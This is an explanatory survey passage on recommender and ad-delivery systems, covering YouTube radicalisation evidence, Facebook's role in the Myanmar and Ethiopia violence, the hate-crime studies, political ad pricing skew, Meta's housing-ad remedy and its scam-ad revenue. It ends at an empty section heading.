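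Browsing records better show how people reach extreme videos, since they include the page visited before each one. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021) examined records from more than 300,000 Americans for 2016 to 2019. They found that far-right viewing was concentrated in a small group who also tended to visit far-right websites, with no sign that YouTube's recommendations were the main cause. Annie Chen and colleagues (2023) combined browsing records with surveys and found that most viewers of extremist channels already held resentful views about race or gender and often subscribed to the channels they watched. Milli and colleagues cite this research to caution against blaming an algorithm, since viewers often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

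A viewer's subscription to a channel doesn't fully rule out the influence of recommendations, because YouTube may have recommended the channel before the viewer subscribed. If the viewing record is too short to include that recommendation, every later visit would be counted as the viewer's own choice.

Researchers can use automated test accounts to separate what a platform recommends from what viewers choose to watch. Haroon and colleagues had each test account watch videos from one of five positions between left and right, then checked what YouTube recommended. Some audits found a drift towards extreme videos, though Wang and colleagues note that the consistent results concern a small proportion of politically extreme users. Other audits found that accounts that watched videos containing misinformation received more recommendations for such videos. None of these studies could show what a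 real person with the same history would have watched next.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues later designed "counterfactual bots" to make that comparison. The bots first watch the same videos as a real person, in the same order. One bot then keeps copying the person's choices, while the others use a fixed rule to choose only from YouTube's recommendations. Any difference between what they watch after that point reflects the effect of the person's own choices beyond that of the recommendations.

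Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 60 per cent of the videos a committed partisan watches are partisan, while an account with the same history that only follows recommendations watches 45 per cent partisan videos. An ordinary audit would report that nearly half of YouTube's recommendations to this viewer are partisan. The counterfactual comparison shows that the viewer would see fewer partisan videos by following recommendations than by choosing for themselves.

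*LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments found YouTube steers users with extreme tastes towards more moderate content. It also reports that recent audits found no extremist rabbit holes and only a very mild narrowing of political range. Researchers still disagree about whether YouTube's recommendations lean left or right overall.

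Even this design cannot show whether recommendations change people's opinions, because a bot has none. If a year of recommendations has already altered a person's tastes, the replayed history includes that change, and the comparison counts it as the viewer's own demand. Only an experiment on people can test whether recommendations create demand. Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) ran several, with nearly 9,000 participants in all, on a site built to resemble YouTube. They varied how far the recommendations favoured one side and found little effect on political attitudes. But the sessions were short, and the rabbit-hole effect is supposed to take months.

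| Design | What it can separate | What remains mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Comment histories | Earlier interests from later ones | Demand, subscriptions, outside links and recommendations |
| Browsing records | Visits by subscription, outside link and recommendation | Existing demand from demand that earlier recommendations created |
| Ordinary test accounts | What the site recommends from what viewers choose | What the site recommends from what real viewers would have found anyway |
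| Counterfactual bots | The effect of recommendations from a real viewer's current choices | Current tastes from the influence of past recommendations |
| Experiments on people | The effect of recommendations from demand, by random assignment | Short-term effects from effects that take months |

The evidence is now fairly strong that YouTube's recommendations since 2019 do not usually lead ordinary viewers into extremism. The evidence for earlier years is weaker, and an average can hide a few people whom recommendations influenced strongly. The evidence also does not show that the site is harmless, since subscribers to an extremist channel can watch it there whether or not YouTube recommends it to others.

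Ghasemian and colleagues also had three language models reorder YouTube's recommendations for 97 people to suit each person's viewing history. Two of the models moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up the list for people who had watched such material before. Telling the models to demote those videos and offer more variety greatly reduced the problem in all three, and their rankings still matched viewers' interests better than YouTube's did.

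The researchers used a language model to identify the problematic videos, and human reviewers agreed with only 62 per cent of its labels. Nobody watched the reordered lists either. Still, the experiment suggests that whether a recommender favours moderate content depends on what its designers set it to optimise, and that better personalisation alone is not enough.

### Short videos and AI-generated images

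YouTube's results may not carry over to TikTok, where what people see depends less on subscriptions and more on the feed itself. Researchers usually study TikTok with test accounts, but *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that attempts to repeat earlier audits often failed and that findings tended to hold only for a short time. The recommendation system and the available videos both change quickly, so a result may be out of date within a month. Repeated audits with a fixed method would be more useful than another single measurement.

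Image generators are a new source of misleading posts. Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein (2024) studied 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images, many of them run by spammers or scammers seeking an audience. Facebook sometimes recommended the images, without labels, to people who did not follow the pages, and comments showed that some viewers took them for real photographs. This is direct evidence that ranking can spread deceptive images beyond a page's followers, but the study could not measure amplification because it had no baseline for how far comparable genuine photographs would have travelled.

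## Hate speech and mass violence in Myanmar and Ethiopia

The most serious accusation against engagement-based ranking is that it helped cause mass killing. This accusation depends on four claims: people posted hateful material, the platform's ranking or recommendations spread it, more people saw it as a result, and this wider exposure caused violence or made it worse. Strong evidence for one claim can't make up for weak evidence for another. For example, if hateful posts would have reached the same people in a chronological feed, ranking didn't contribute to the violence, even if the posts themselves did.

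### Facebook in Myanmar before 2017

In the early 2010s a SIM card in Myanmar could cost more than $200. Foreign phone companies entered the market in 2014 and sold cards for about $1.50, and millions of people went online for the first time, mostly through Facebook. By 2018, according to GZERO Media's *Digital incitement*, Facebook had about 18 million users there, or roughly a third of the population.

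Riots in Mandalay in July 2014 were an early warning. They followed a false story on Facebook that Muslim tea-shop owners had raped a Buddhist woman, which the nationalist monk U Wirathu shared. Two people died. The violence subsided after the authorities blocked Facebook, but they also imposed a curfew, so the effect of the block is unclear. The link between a post and violence is more direct here than in almost any case from 2017, although Wirathu had a large following and may not have needed a ranking system to reach the rioters.

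Hostility towards the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim ethnic group in Rakhine State, is much older than Facebook. The state had long restricted their citizenship, movement, marriages and births. On 25 August 2017 Rohingya insurgents attacked at least 30 security posts, and the army began what it called clearance operations the same day. Soldiers killed and raped civilians and burned villages, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh, as Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) recounts.

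### Who was posting

In 2018 Reuters found more than 1,000 hateful posts, including some that called Rohingya and other Muslims dogs and maggots and urged people to shoot them, according to the Taipei Times (2021). Some had been online since 2012. One post that said Myanmar did not tolerate invaders had drawn 47,000 reactions and nearly 10,000 shares by August 2018.

The army wrote much of this material itself. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), a United Nations body that collects evidence of serious crimes, analysed 43 Facebook pages from July to December 2017 and concluded that they formed a secret military network that could reach millions. The Star's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024) reports that most of the pages had no visible link to the army and that some covered celebrity news and popular culture.

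When Facebook removed 52 pages and 18 accounts linked to Myanmar's military in August 2018, it said that almost 12 million people followed them. A page with a large following can reach many people even through a chronological feed, especially if it posts often. Ranking may have spread the military's posts further, but the size of that effect can't be measured from follower counts.

### The genocide judgment

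On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that settles disputes between states, ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya in 2017. The Gambia had brought the case. The IIMM's page *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar* confirms the ruling and lists a report on anti-Rohingya hate speech on Facebook among the material the IIMM shared with both sides.

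The International Court of Justice found that the military had organised a coordinated network on Facebook that portrayed the Rohingya as a threat, and it took this into account when deciding whether Myanmar intended to destroy the group, according to Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026). Propaganda can show what its author intended even if it persuades no one, so the court could use the posts as evidence of intent without deciding how many people saw them or what those people then did.

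Meta, Facebook's parent company, was not a party to the case, which concerned Myanmar's responsibility as a state. Aceris Law's summary includes no finding about ranking or recommendations. Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) reports that the judges also rejected a separate claim that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited private individuals to commit genocide. The court required "fully conclusive" proof of incitement, so its rejection of that claim doesn't mean the hate speech was harmless. But it is a mistake to cite the judgment as a ruling that Facebook's algorithm caused genocide.

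### The reviews of 2018

In 2018, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar called the role of social media "significant" in a country where, for most users, "Facebook is the Internet". It criticised the company's response as slow and ineffective. The mission left open how far posts had led to discrimination and violence and called for an independent and thorough examination of that question, although people often cite its report as having settled it.

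Facebook commissioned its own review from BSR, a consultancy on corporate responsibility, and published it in November 2018. BSR found that people had used Facebook to spread hate and that posts had been linked to violence offline. The review focused on the company's rules, its enforcement of them and its dealings with local organisations. Facebook accepted that it had not done enough before 2018 to stop people using the site to incite violence, but this admission was about moderation and did not address whether the company's own software had promoted the posts.

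### Evidence about recommendations

Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) argues that Facebook's ranking algorithms actively promoted content inciting hatred of the Rohingya, and that Meta substantially contributed to the harm they suffered and owes them a remedy. Much of its evidence comes from the Facebook Papers, internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021.

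In 2020 Facebook investigated how a video of Wirathu, whom it had banned in 2018, was spreading. It found that more than 70 per cent of the video's views came from "chaining", in which Facebook suggests or automatically plays another video when one finishes. These viewers had not searched for the video (Fortune, 2022).

This is direct evidence that recommendations spread hateful content in Myanmar, but it doesn't measure how much they amplified it. At least 70 per cent of the video's views came from chaining, so without chaining it might have lost more than two thirds of its audience, assuming few of those viewers would have found it another way. But if ordinary videos also got 70 per cent of their views from chaining, the system treated Wirathu's video like any other. The investigation also took place three years after the massacres.

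In an August 2019 document cited by Amnesty International, a Facebook employee wrote that there was "compelling evidence" that virality, recommendations and optimising for engagement were a significant part of why hate speech and misinformation flourished across Facebook as a whole. In 2016, Facebook researchers studying extremist groups in Germany had written that "our recommendation systems grow the problem", and attributed 64 per cent of new memberships in those groups to the company's recommendation tools.

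Other evidence shows that Facebook failed to remove hate speech. In 2015 the company had only two people checking posts in Burmese. Facebook acted on about 2 per cent of hate speech, according to a July 2019 document quoted in The Diplomat's *Meta Should Pay Reparations to Rohingya Refugees, Rights Group Says* (2022). Activists had been warning the company about Myanmar for years.

| Evidence | Date | Place | What it concerns |
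|---|---|---|---|
| Two moderators working in Burmese | 2015 | Myanmar | Moderation |
| Recommendations "grow the problem" | 2016 | Germany | Recommendation |
| Action on about 2 per cent of hate speech | 2019 | Facebook generally | Moderation |
| Product design helps hate speech flourish | 2019 | Facebook generally | Ranking and recommendation |
| 70 per cent of a video's views from chaining | 2020 | Myanmar | Recommendation |

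None of this evidence measures the effect of Facebook's ranking in Myanmar before or during the 2017 killings. It is reasonable to infer that a system that promoted hateful material in Germany in 2016 and in Myanmar in 2020 also did so in Myanmar in 2017, since the feed was already ranking posts by predicted engagement. This inference does not show how large the effect was. Facebook's change to "meaningful social interactions" came in 2018, too late to have contributed to the killings.

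Amnesty argues that even well-funded moderation would probably not have prevented the harm, because it leaves the amplification in place. Facebook had hardly tried moderation in Myanmar, so what happened there doesn't test this claim. Removing a post quickly would have stopped the ranking system from promoting it. Moderators still miss many posts. DVB's *Meta's moderation shift leaves Myanmar nationalities exposed to online hate* (2026) reports that Human Rights Myanmar monitored hate speech on Facebook for a year, and more than a third of the posts it flagged were still public a month later.

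The link between exposure and killing is the hardest to test. The ICJ held Myanmar's security forces responsible for the killings, and soldiers acting on orders may not have needed persuading. Facebook could still have contributed to the violence by making soldiers more brutal, encouraging civilians to join in, or reducing opposition to the campaign among the Buddhist majority. Each effect would need its own evidence, such as testimony from perpetrators about what they had read.

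### Meta's reply and the Rohingya lawsuits

According to PBS News' *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (2022), Meta has long presented itself as a neutral platform in Myanmar that malicious people misused and that it failed to moderate adequately. In reply to Amnesty, the company said it supported efforts to hold Myanmar's army accountable, had voluntarily given data to the IIMM and The Gambia, and used guidance from the UN mission and the 2018 review in its safety work. The reply did not address the claim about recommendations. But in 2019 Facebook had announced that it was reducing the distribution of everything posted by repeat rule-breakers in Myanmar, which suggests it saw distribution as part of the problem.

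The Gambia had to go to an American court to seek posts that Facebook had deleted. In September 2021 a magistrate judge, Zia Faruqui, ordered the company to hand them over and said it had "stumbled" by not sharing them. A district judge set the order aside that December because of a federal law on the privacy of electronic communications.

Rohingya refugees began legal action against the company in the United States and Britain in the same month, alleging that its algorithms had amplified hate speech. The American claim sought more than $150 billion. A federal court in California dismissed it without a trial, so the court never tested the evidence about ranking. American law also gives platforms broad immunity for what their users post.

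### Ethiopia

Ethiopia's federal government and its allies fought forces from the northern region of Tigray from November 2020 to November 2022. People on several sides committed atrocities, and many used Facebook to accuse ethnic groups of treachery or call for their removal. In October 2023, Amnesty International published *A Death Sentence for My Father*, a report on Meta's role in abuses against Tigrayans. It argues that Facebook's algorithms greatly increased the spread of hostile posts and that its moderators failed to find and remove them.

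The report takes its title from the killing of Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University. In October 2021, Facebook posts named him, showed his photograph and accused him of helping Tigrayan forces. His son Abrham reported the posts and asked Facebook to take them down. On 3 November, gunmen shot Meareg outside his home.

Abrham Meareg sued Meta in December 2022. He filed the case in Kenya's High Court because moderators in Nairobi had handled Facebook posts from the region. Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian human rights researcher who had received threats online, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation, joined him. They want a fund of about $1.6 billion for victims of hate and violence on Facebook, more moderators, and changes to stop the algorithm promoting incitement.

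Meta argued that a Kenyan court had no authority over an American company. The High Court rejected this argument in April 2025 and allowed the case to proceed. The court made no finding about the algorithm or the cause of Meareg's death.

The allegation links a named victim to particular posts and a death a few weeks later, which makes it far more specific than most evidence from Myanmar. To show that ranking mattered, the claimants would need records of who saw the posts and how the posts reached them. The killers may have followed the page that published the posts, heard the accusations elsewhere or already known where Meareg lived. The complaint about moderation needs less of this evidence, because Facebook could have removed the posts however they were spreading.

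Internal documents show that in 2020 Facebook had no automated system for detecting hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, two of Ethiopia's most widely spoken languages. In 2021, staff warned that armed groups were using the site to incite violence and that existing measures were not enough.

Meta replied that hate speech and incitement break its rules, that it invests heavily in finding such posts, and that it employs people with local knowledge and has improved detection in Ethiopia's main languages. It has also said that fewer than a tenth of Ethiopians use Facebook. Even a small audience can be dangerous, though, if it includes armed men looking for a particular person. The authorities cut off the internet in Tigray for most of the war, so posts were more likely to influence people elsewhere in the country and Ethiopians abroad than civilians in the war zone.

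### Studies of social media and hate crime

Economists have better evidence on whether social media leads to violence, though from countries at peace. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied more than 3,300 attacks on refugees in Germany between 2015 and early 2017. They measured anti-refugee sentiment by counting weekly posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a right-wing party, and estimated how many people in each municipality used that page. To measure general Facebook use, they counted local followers of the page for Nutella, the chocolate spread.

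Müller and Schwarz compared places with heavy and light use in the same weeks. Simply comparing different weeks would be misleading, because a crime by a refugee could lead to both angry posts and attacks. The following numbers are invented.

| Attacks per 100 towns | Week with few anti-refugee posts | Week with many | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light Facebook use | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Heavy Facebook use | 3 | 6 | 3 |

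News that affects all towns equally might explain an increase of 1 everywhere, but not the extra 2 in towns with heavy Facebook use. Those towns might have more people whom the news would anger, so Müller and Schwarz also looked at outages of Facebook and of local internet services. An outage cuts people off from posts without changing their opinions or the week's news. If posts contribute to attacks, the extra attacks should disappear during an outage. Müller and Schwarz found that the link between posts and attacks largely disappeared during outages.

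Their second study, *From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (2023), used chance differences in where Twitter first spread. Twitter became popular at the South by Southwest festival in Texas in March 2007, and counties where more of the festival's followers joined that month still had more Twitter users years later. The researchers compared these counties with ones where similar people had joined just before the festival. After Donald Trump began his presidential campaign in June 2015, hate crimes against Muslims rose more in the counties with heavier Twitter use. Trump's tweets about Muslims also predicted more such crimes over the following days.

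A study of Russia by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2019) found that greater use of the social network VK led to more ethnic hate crime in cities where nationalists were already popular, but had little effect elsewhere. VK had spread earlier in cities that had more of its founder's university contemporaries, so the researchers could compare cities where VK use differed for reasons unrelated to prejudice.

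These studies make it plausible that hateful posts contribute to violence, particularly where hostility is already strong, as it was in Myanmar. But they rely on incomplete official or activist records of hate crime, and a few attacks by individuals are very different from a military campaign.

### Why access is not the same as ranking

Someone who loses access to Facebook loses the ranked feed, private messages, groups, event pages and posts from friends. An outage study therefore measures the effect of the whole service. Suppose a region would have 100 attacks a year without a platform and has 115 with it. If a chronological version of the platform would lead to 112 attacks, ranking accounts for 3 of the extra 15. If it would lead to 103, ranking accounts for 12. An outage study would estimate an effect of 15 in both cases.

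The difference is especially clear in the American study, because Twitter's timeline was still chronological in the first months of Trump's campaign. Radio propaganda during the 1994 Rwandan genocide involved no ranking. David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared villages that could receive the extremist station RTLM with nearby villages where hills blocked the signal, and attributed about a tenth of participation in the violence to the broadcasts.

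To isolate the effect of ranking on violence, researchers would need to compare places where people used the same platform with different feeds. A company could randomly assign districts to different rankings, but giving one a feed expected to cause more killing would be indefensible. Researchers could more safely use records of past changes. If Facebook reduced the distribution of reshared posts in one region before another, researchers with access to its data could check whether people there saw less incitement and whether attacks then fell.

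## How ad delivery chooses an audience

Ads in a feed go through two rounds of selection. In ad targeting, the advertiser chooses who may see an ad, such as women under 40 in Ohio or everyone on an uploaded list of email addresses. In ad delivery, the platform then chooses who within that audience sees it. Most public arguments about political advertising, including the one over Cambridge Analytica, have been about targeting. But a platform can deliver an ad to a lopsided audience even when the advertiser asked for a balanced one.

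### The auction

Whenever there is room for an ad in someone's feed, the platform holds an auction among the ads whose targeting includes that person. On Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, the highest bid doesn't necessarily win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks the competing ads:

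total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click a link. The quality score estimates how good the ad's text and images are. The first part of the formula works like the weighted score for ordinary posts, except that the weight is an amount of money.

Suppose a campaign wants to reach two people, and the strongest rival ad for each has a total value of 10 cents. The first person has a 2 per cent chance of clicking on the campaign's ad and the second has a 1 per cent chance. Ignoring the quality score, the campaign must bid more than $5 per click to reach the first person (0.02 × $5 = 10 cents) and more than $10 to reach the second, because the second person is half as likely to click.

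Advertisers rarely see these bids because they usually set a budget and let Meta's software bid for them. The only sign they see of a higher price is a smaller audience. In another invented example, a campaign targets 1,000 supporters who cost 1 cent each to reach and 1,000 opponents who cost 2 cents each. The software buys the cheapest views first, so it reaches the supporters before the opponents.

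| Budget | Supporters reached | Opponents reached | Supporters' share of the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1,000 | 0 | 100% |
| $20 | 1,000 | 500 | 67% |
| $30 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

The campaign targeted both groups equally, but it reaches them equally only if it can afford everyone.

Competition between advertisers can also skew an audience, even if everyone is equally likely to respond. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) cites research by Lambrecht and Tucker on ads for careers in science and technology. The advertiser wanted to reach both men and women, but more men saw the ads because other advertisers were bidding more for women's attention.

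### Political ads with identical targeting

In *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues tested whether Facebook's system delivers political ads along party lines. They registered as political advertisers and spent about $13,000. Most of their ads copied real ones from Donald Trump's and Bernie Sanders's presidential campaigns, and others were neutral ads that encouraged people to vote.

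Facebook tells advertisers where an ad's viewers live but not which party they belong to. The researchers therefore used North Carolina's public voter records to upload lists of Democrats from one half of the state and Republicans from the other, so that a viewer's location revealed their party. They also made lists with the two halves swapped, to keep regional differences from looking like party differences. They trimmed the lists until Facebook estimated that it could reach about as many Democrats as Republicans each day.

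The ads ran at the same time, from the same account, with the same targeting and budget.

| Ad | Share of viewers who were registered Democrats |
|---|---|
| Sanders | about 69% |
| Neutral | 47% |
| Trump | about 39% |

The neutral ad drew a fairly even audience, so the lists can't explain the gap between the other two. But when the researchers uploaded lists of political campaign donors, they found no significant difference between the ads. They suggest that Facebook may not have known enough about the donors to predict their interests. This test also used half as many ads, so it was less likely to detect a small skew.

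The skew appeared again when the researchers used Facebook's own categories for people likely to engage with liberal or conservative content. In all nine combinations of ad, place and audience they tried, the Sanders ad reached a more liberal audience than the Trump ad. The difference tended to be smaller when the target audience was larger. The researchers guess that a large conservative audience contains enough people whom Facebook expects to be interested in a Sanders ad, while a small one has too few.

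### The price of reaching the other side

A campaign may want to reach its opponents' supporters. To see what this costs, Ali and colleagues ran ads to separate liberal and conservative audiences for a week. They told Facebook to reach as many different people as possible and to show each person the ad at most once that week, so Facebook had no instruction to look for people who would click. The table gives the first day's results among conservatives.

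| Ad | Conservatives reached | Cost per thousand views |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | 7,588 | $10.98 |
| Neutral | 6,584 | $12.65 |
| Sanders | 4,772 | $15.39 |

The Sanders ad cost 40 per cent more per view than the Trump ad. The Trump ad cost about 13 per cent less than the neutral ad, and the Sanders ad cost about 22 per cent more. Among liberals, the pattern reversed.

These averages understate the gap, because each additional thousand people costs more to reach than the last, and after a week the Trump ad had reached 21,792 conservatives while the Sanders ad had reached 17,964. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, published in 2021, Ali and colleagues compare the ads after each had reached the same number of people. On that basis, a campaign paid between two and three and a half times as much as its rival to reach people on the rival's political side.

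Facebook defends this kind of pricing as a way to show people relevant ads, and many campaigns do mainly want to reach their own supporters, to raise money or get them to vote. More advertising across party lines might not reduce partisanship, either. The 2019 paper cites an experiment by Bail and colleagues in which exposure to opposing politicians' messages appeared to make people more partisan. But a candidate who wants to persuade the other side's supporters pays more to reach them than the opponent does, and Facebook does not tell the candidate this. Other researchers have removed political ads from people's feeds to study whether the ads change votes.

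### A landing page that only Facebook saw

The researchers designed a further test to rule out one explanation for these results, that Facebook was responding to its users' reactions to the ads. If conservatives ignored or hid the Sanders ad, the system could have learned to show it to fewer of them.

Researchers made a plain ad with an American flag and a call to register to vote, and ran identical copies that linked to different pages on a site they controlled. Facebook's software automatically visits the page behind an ad to work out what the ad is about. When the software visited one copy's page, the researchers' server sent it material from Trump's campaign website, and for another copy it sent material from Sanders's. People who clicked the ad instead went to a government page about registering to vote.

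All the viewers saw the same ad and ended up at the same place, so their reactions could have differed only by chance. Facebook still delivered the "Sanders" copy to a more liberal audience than the "Trump" copy. According to the 2021 paper, showing either copy to the opposing side cost 1.4 times as much as showing that side the rival copy. In the 2019 version, the figures were 1.5 times in one direction and 1.2 in the other.

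The test isolates how Facebook judges an ad from its content, before anyone responds to it. It doesn't show whether Facebook is predicting clicks, predicting which ads people would rather not see, or doing something else. The premium was also smaller than the one for the real campaign ads, so users' reactions may add to the effect. Among the week-long ads, those with a larger share of "like" and "love" reactions cost less, though there were only a handful of them. The two tests also used audiences of very different sizes, so the premiums aren't strictly comparable.

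Ali and colleagues stress that their findings apply only to their own ads. Real campaigns have longer histories on the platform and much bigger budgets, and because the two candidates came from opposing parties, the results don't show how Facebook treats rivals within one party. The researchers got similar results when they repeated some of the tests from a second account, and when they ran some of the ads separately so that they did not compete with one another. Small budgets are also common among political ads on Facebook, 82 per cent of which cost less than $100, according to research cited in the 2019 version.

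The results suggest that a popular reform, limiting how narrowly campaigns can target election ads, may transfer the choice of audience from the campaign to the platform. A broader target audience gives the delivery system more people to choose from. Google announced such limits in 2019 so that more people would see election ads and could answer them.

### Race, gender and the 2022 settlement

The same team had already found that Facebook's delivery system sorted job ads by race and gender. They aimed all the ads at balanced audiences, but Facebook showed cashier jobs mostly to women, taxi-driving jobs mostly to Black users, and jobs in artificial intelligence and the lumber industry mostly to white men. An ad's content alone could change the share of women in its audience from less than 15 per cent to more than 95 per cent.

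A skewed audience for housing, employment or credit ads can amount to illegal discrimination. In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice over housing ads and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System. While an ad is running, the system compares each demographic group's share of the ad's views with that group's share of all ad views among the people the advertiser targeted. If men account for 50 per cent of all ad views in that audience but only 40 per cent of the ad's views, the variance is 10 percentage points. The system then changes the bids to bring the two shares closer.

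Imana and colleagues ran the first independent test of the system, using 36 pairs of ads that differed only in whether it was on. They switched it on by labelling ads for things like golf and hair products as housing ads. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the racial mix of viewers was more than 10 points off target without the system and within 10 points with it. Gender skews were mostly small even without the system.

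The researchers had to estimate the target by averaging the results of the ads with the system on, so some of the improvement is automatic. The raw audience figures, which don't depend on that estimate, also changed substantially. Black users' share of the audience for the hair product ad fell from 60–65 per cent without the system to 43–44 per cent when the researchers labelled it as a housing ad.

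Meta has voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit ads, where it seems to have much less effect. The hair product ad still went to an audience that was 55 to 60 per cent Black when it was labelled as an employment or credit ad. This comparison rests on one ad run three times per label, but the result is consistent with the settlement, which sets targets only for housing.

The remedy also has drawbacks. Across all the pairs, ads reached 9.8 per cent fewer people with the system on, and each person reached cost 12 per cent more. In four of six closely examined pairs, the audience became more even, but both groups saw less of the ad. The settlement allows this because it doesn't stop the total number of views from falling. It also measures balance by views rather than people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly balanced.

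Advertisers can also correct a skew by splitting a campaign into several, each with its own budget for one group. Imana and colleagues found that this reached more people than Meta's system at a lower cost. Corpus and Koenecke tried a version on Google Search with an American state agency that advertised help for small businesses and wanted to reach men and women equally. Before the split, when the agency asked for as many clicks as possible, men received 55 per cent of the views that Google could assign to a gender. When it asked for "conversions", further clicks that showed real use of the website, men's share was 48.6 per cent, with no consistent skew from week to week.

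The agency's two campaigns were otherwise identical, so the choice of what to optimise probably affected who saw the ads. Men clicked on the ad more often, while women were slightly more likely to go on to use the site. As with feeds, clicks were easier to measure than use of the site but mattered less. Separate budgets for men and women reduced men's share in the first campaign from 55 to 52 per cent, but raised the cost of each view.

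### Does the political skew persist?

Newer studies find that parties still reach different audiences at different prices, though none repeats the 2019 test exactly. The closest is *The Cost of Reach* (2025), in which Votta, Dobber and colleagues placed 135 identical ads with the help of three Dutch parties. A 2024 conference abstract, *Investigating the Meta ad delivery algorithm with Dutch political parties*, appears to describe the same experiment and reports that one party paid 7.5 to 10 per cent less than the others to reach 1,000 people, even though the text, images, budget and timing were the same. The researchers had predicted that parties would pay less to reach audiences politically closer to them, but the results did not always support this. The study is therefore better evidence that Meta's prices vary by party than that they depend on how closely an audience agrees with the party.

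Other researchers have analysed real campaigns, which reveals more about actual elections but makes causes harder to identify. LMU's *How the Meta algorithm influences election advertising* reports that in Germany's 2021 election, the far-right AfD got the most views for its money and the Greens got the fewest. In India, Facebook charged the governing Bharatiya Janata Party less than its rivals in nine of ten elections, according to the University of Auckland's *Who decides which political ads you see online?* (2026). Parties run different ads for different audiences, so these gaps could reflect the ads' content or the competition for those voters, as well as any difference in how the platform treats the parties themselves.

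Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026) studied more than 110,000 ads from the 2024 European Parliament elections in 25 countries, taking account of the parties' targeting choices. Other things being equal, the male share of the audience was 6 percentage points higher for populist parties' ads than for other parties' ads. This is good evidence that ad delivery was still sorting political audiences in 2024, although the researchers could see only who received the ads, not how the auction chose them.

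Such work has become much harder to repeat in the European Union because Meta and Google stopped selling political ads there in October 2025, when new rules on transparency and targeting came into force. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* argues that the withdrawal hurt mainstream German parties most, because they had used the ads much more than the far right had. A party that bought fewer ads can lose little when they disappear, even if it was paying the lowest price per view.

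### Fraudulent ads

An ad auction that rewards likely responses also benefits scammers. Horwitz (2025), reporting for Reuters on internal documents, found that Meta had projected in late 2024 that about 10 per cent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. The figure includes ads for illegal casinos and prohibited medical products. For the narrower category of ads that showed clear signs of fraud, Horwitz reports internal estimates of 15 billion views a day and about $7 billion in annual revenue.

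Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said that it included many legitimate ads and that the company later found the true figure was lower, but he declined to give it. He added that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads in 2025. The fall in reports is encouraging, but it could also mean that fewer people bother to report scam ads. In a statement quoted in Cavaglieri's *Leaked Meta documents predicted 10% of its revenue came from scam ads*, the company objected that the documents show its efforts to measure the problem but omit much of its response.

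According to the documents, Meta bans an advertiser only when its software is at least 95 per cent certain of fraud. If the software's predictions are accurate, 90 of every 100 advertisers it rates 90 per cent likely to be fraudulent are frauds, and all 100 can keep advertising. The high threshold protects honest businesses from wrongful bans, and it also protects Meta's revenue. According to a February 2025 document, the team that vets suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost more than 0.15 per cent of the company's total revenue. Stone said this was a projection and not a hard limit.

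Suspected fraudsters who fall short of the threshold face "penalty bids", which force them to pay more to win an auction. Stone said the aim was to make them less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. The drop in revenue suggests that the penalty was not only a way to charge fraudsters more, although the higher prices made up for some of the lost sales.

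The documents also note that people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because Meta's system is designed to match ads to users' interests. Under the auction formula, this could undermine the penalty. Suppose the penalty halves the value of a suspected scammer's bid, and the scammer bids $10 per click. For a user with a 1 per cent chance of clicking, the ad's value falls from 10 cents to 5. For a user who has clicked on such ads before and has a 2 per cent chance of clicking, it falls from 20 cents to 10. The penalised ad then competes for the second user as strongly as it would have competed for the first without a penalty.

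Delivery can also move fraud from one country to another. When Taiwan required Meta to verify every advertiser's identity, Meta found in its own tests that the blocked ads went to users in other countries. According to the documents, verification reduced scam ads by up to 29 per cent in the places that required it, but some of the harm and much of the lost revenue reappeared elsewhere. Meta estimated that verifying advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8 per cent. Stone said that verification was no "silver bullet" and that 70 per cent of revenue already came from advertisers Meta considers verified.

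Taiwan threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta complied after its staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit there. Over 2025 Taiwan fined Meta about $590,000 for four violations. That December the US Virgin Islands sued the company for allegedly profiting from scams, which Meta denies, and the European Commission confirmed that it had formally asked Meta how it manages the risks from scam ads. In Britain, the consumer group Which? has urged the regulator, Ofcom, to bring in the codes on fraudulent advertising that the Online Safety Act provides for.

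## The 2016 elections

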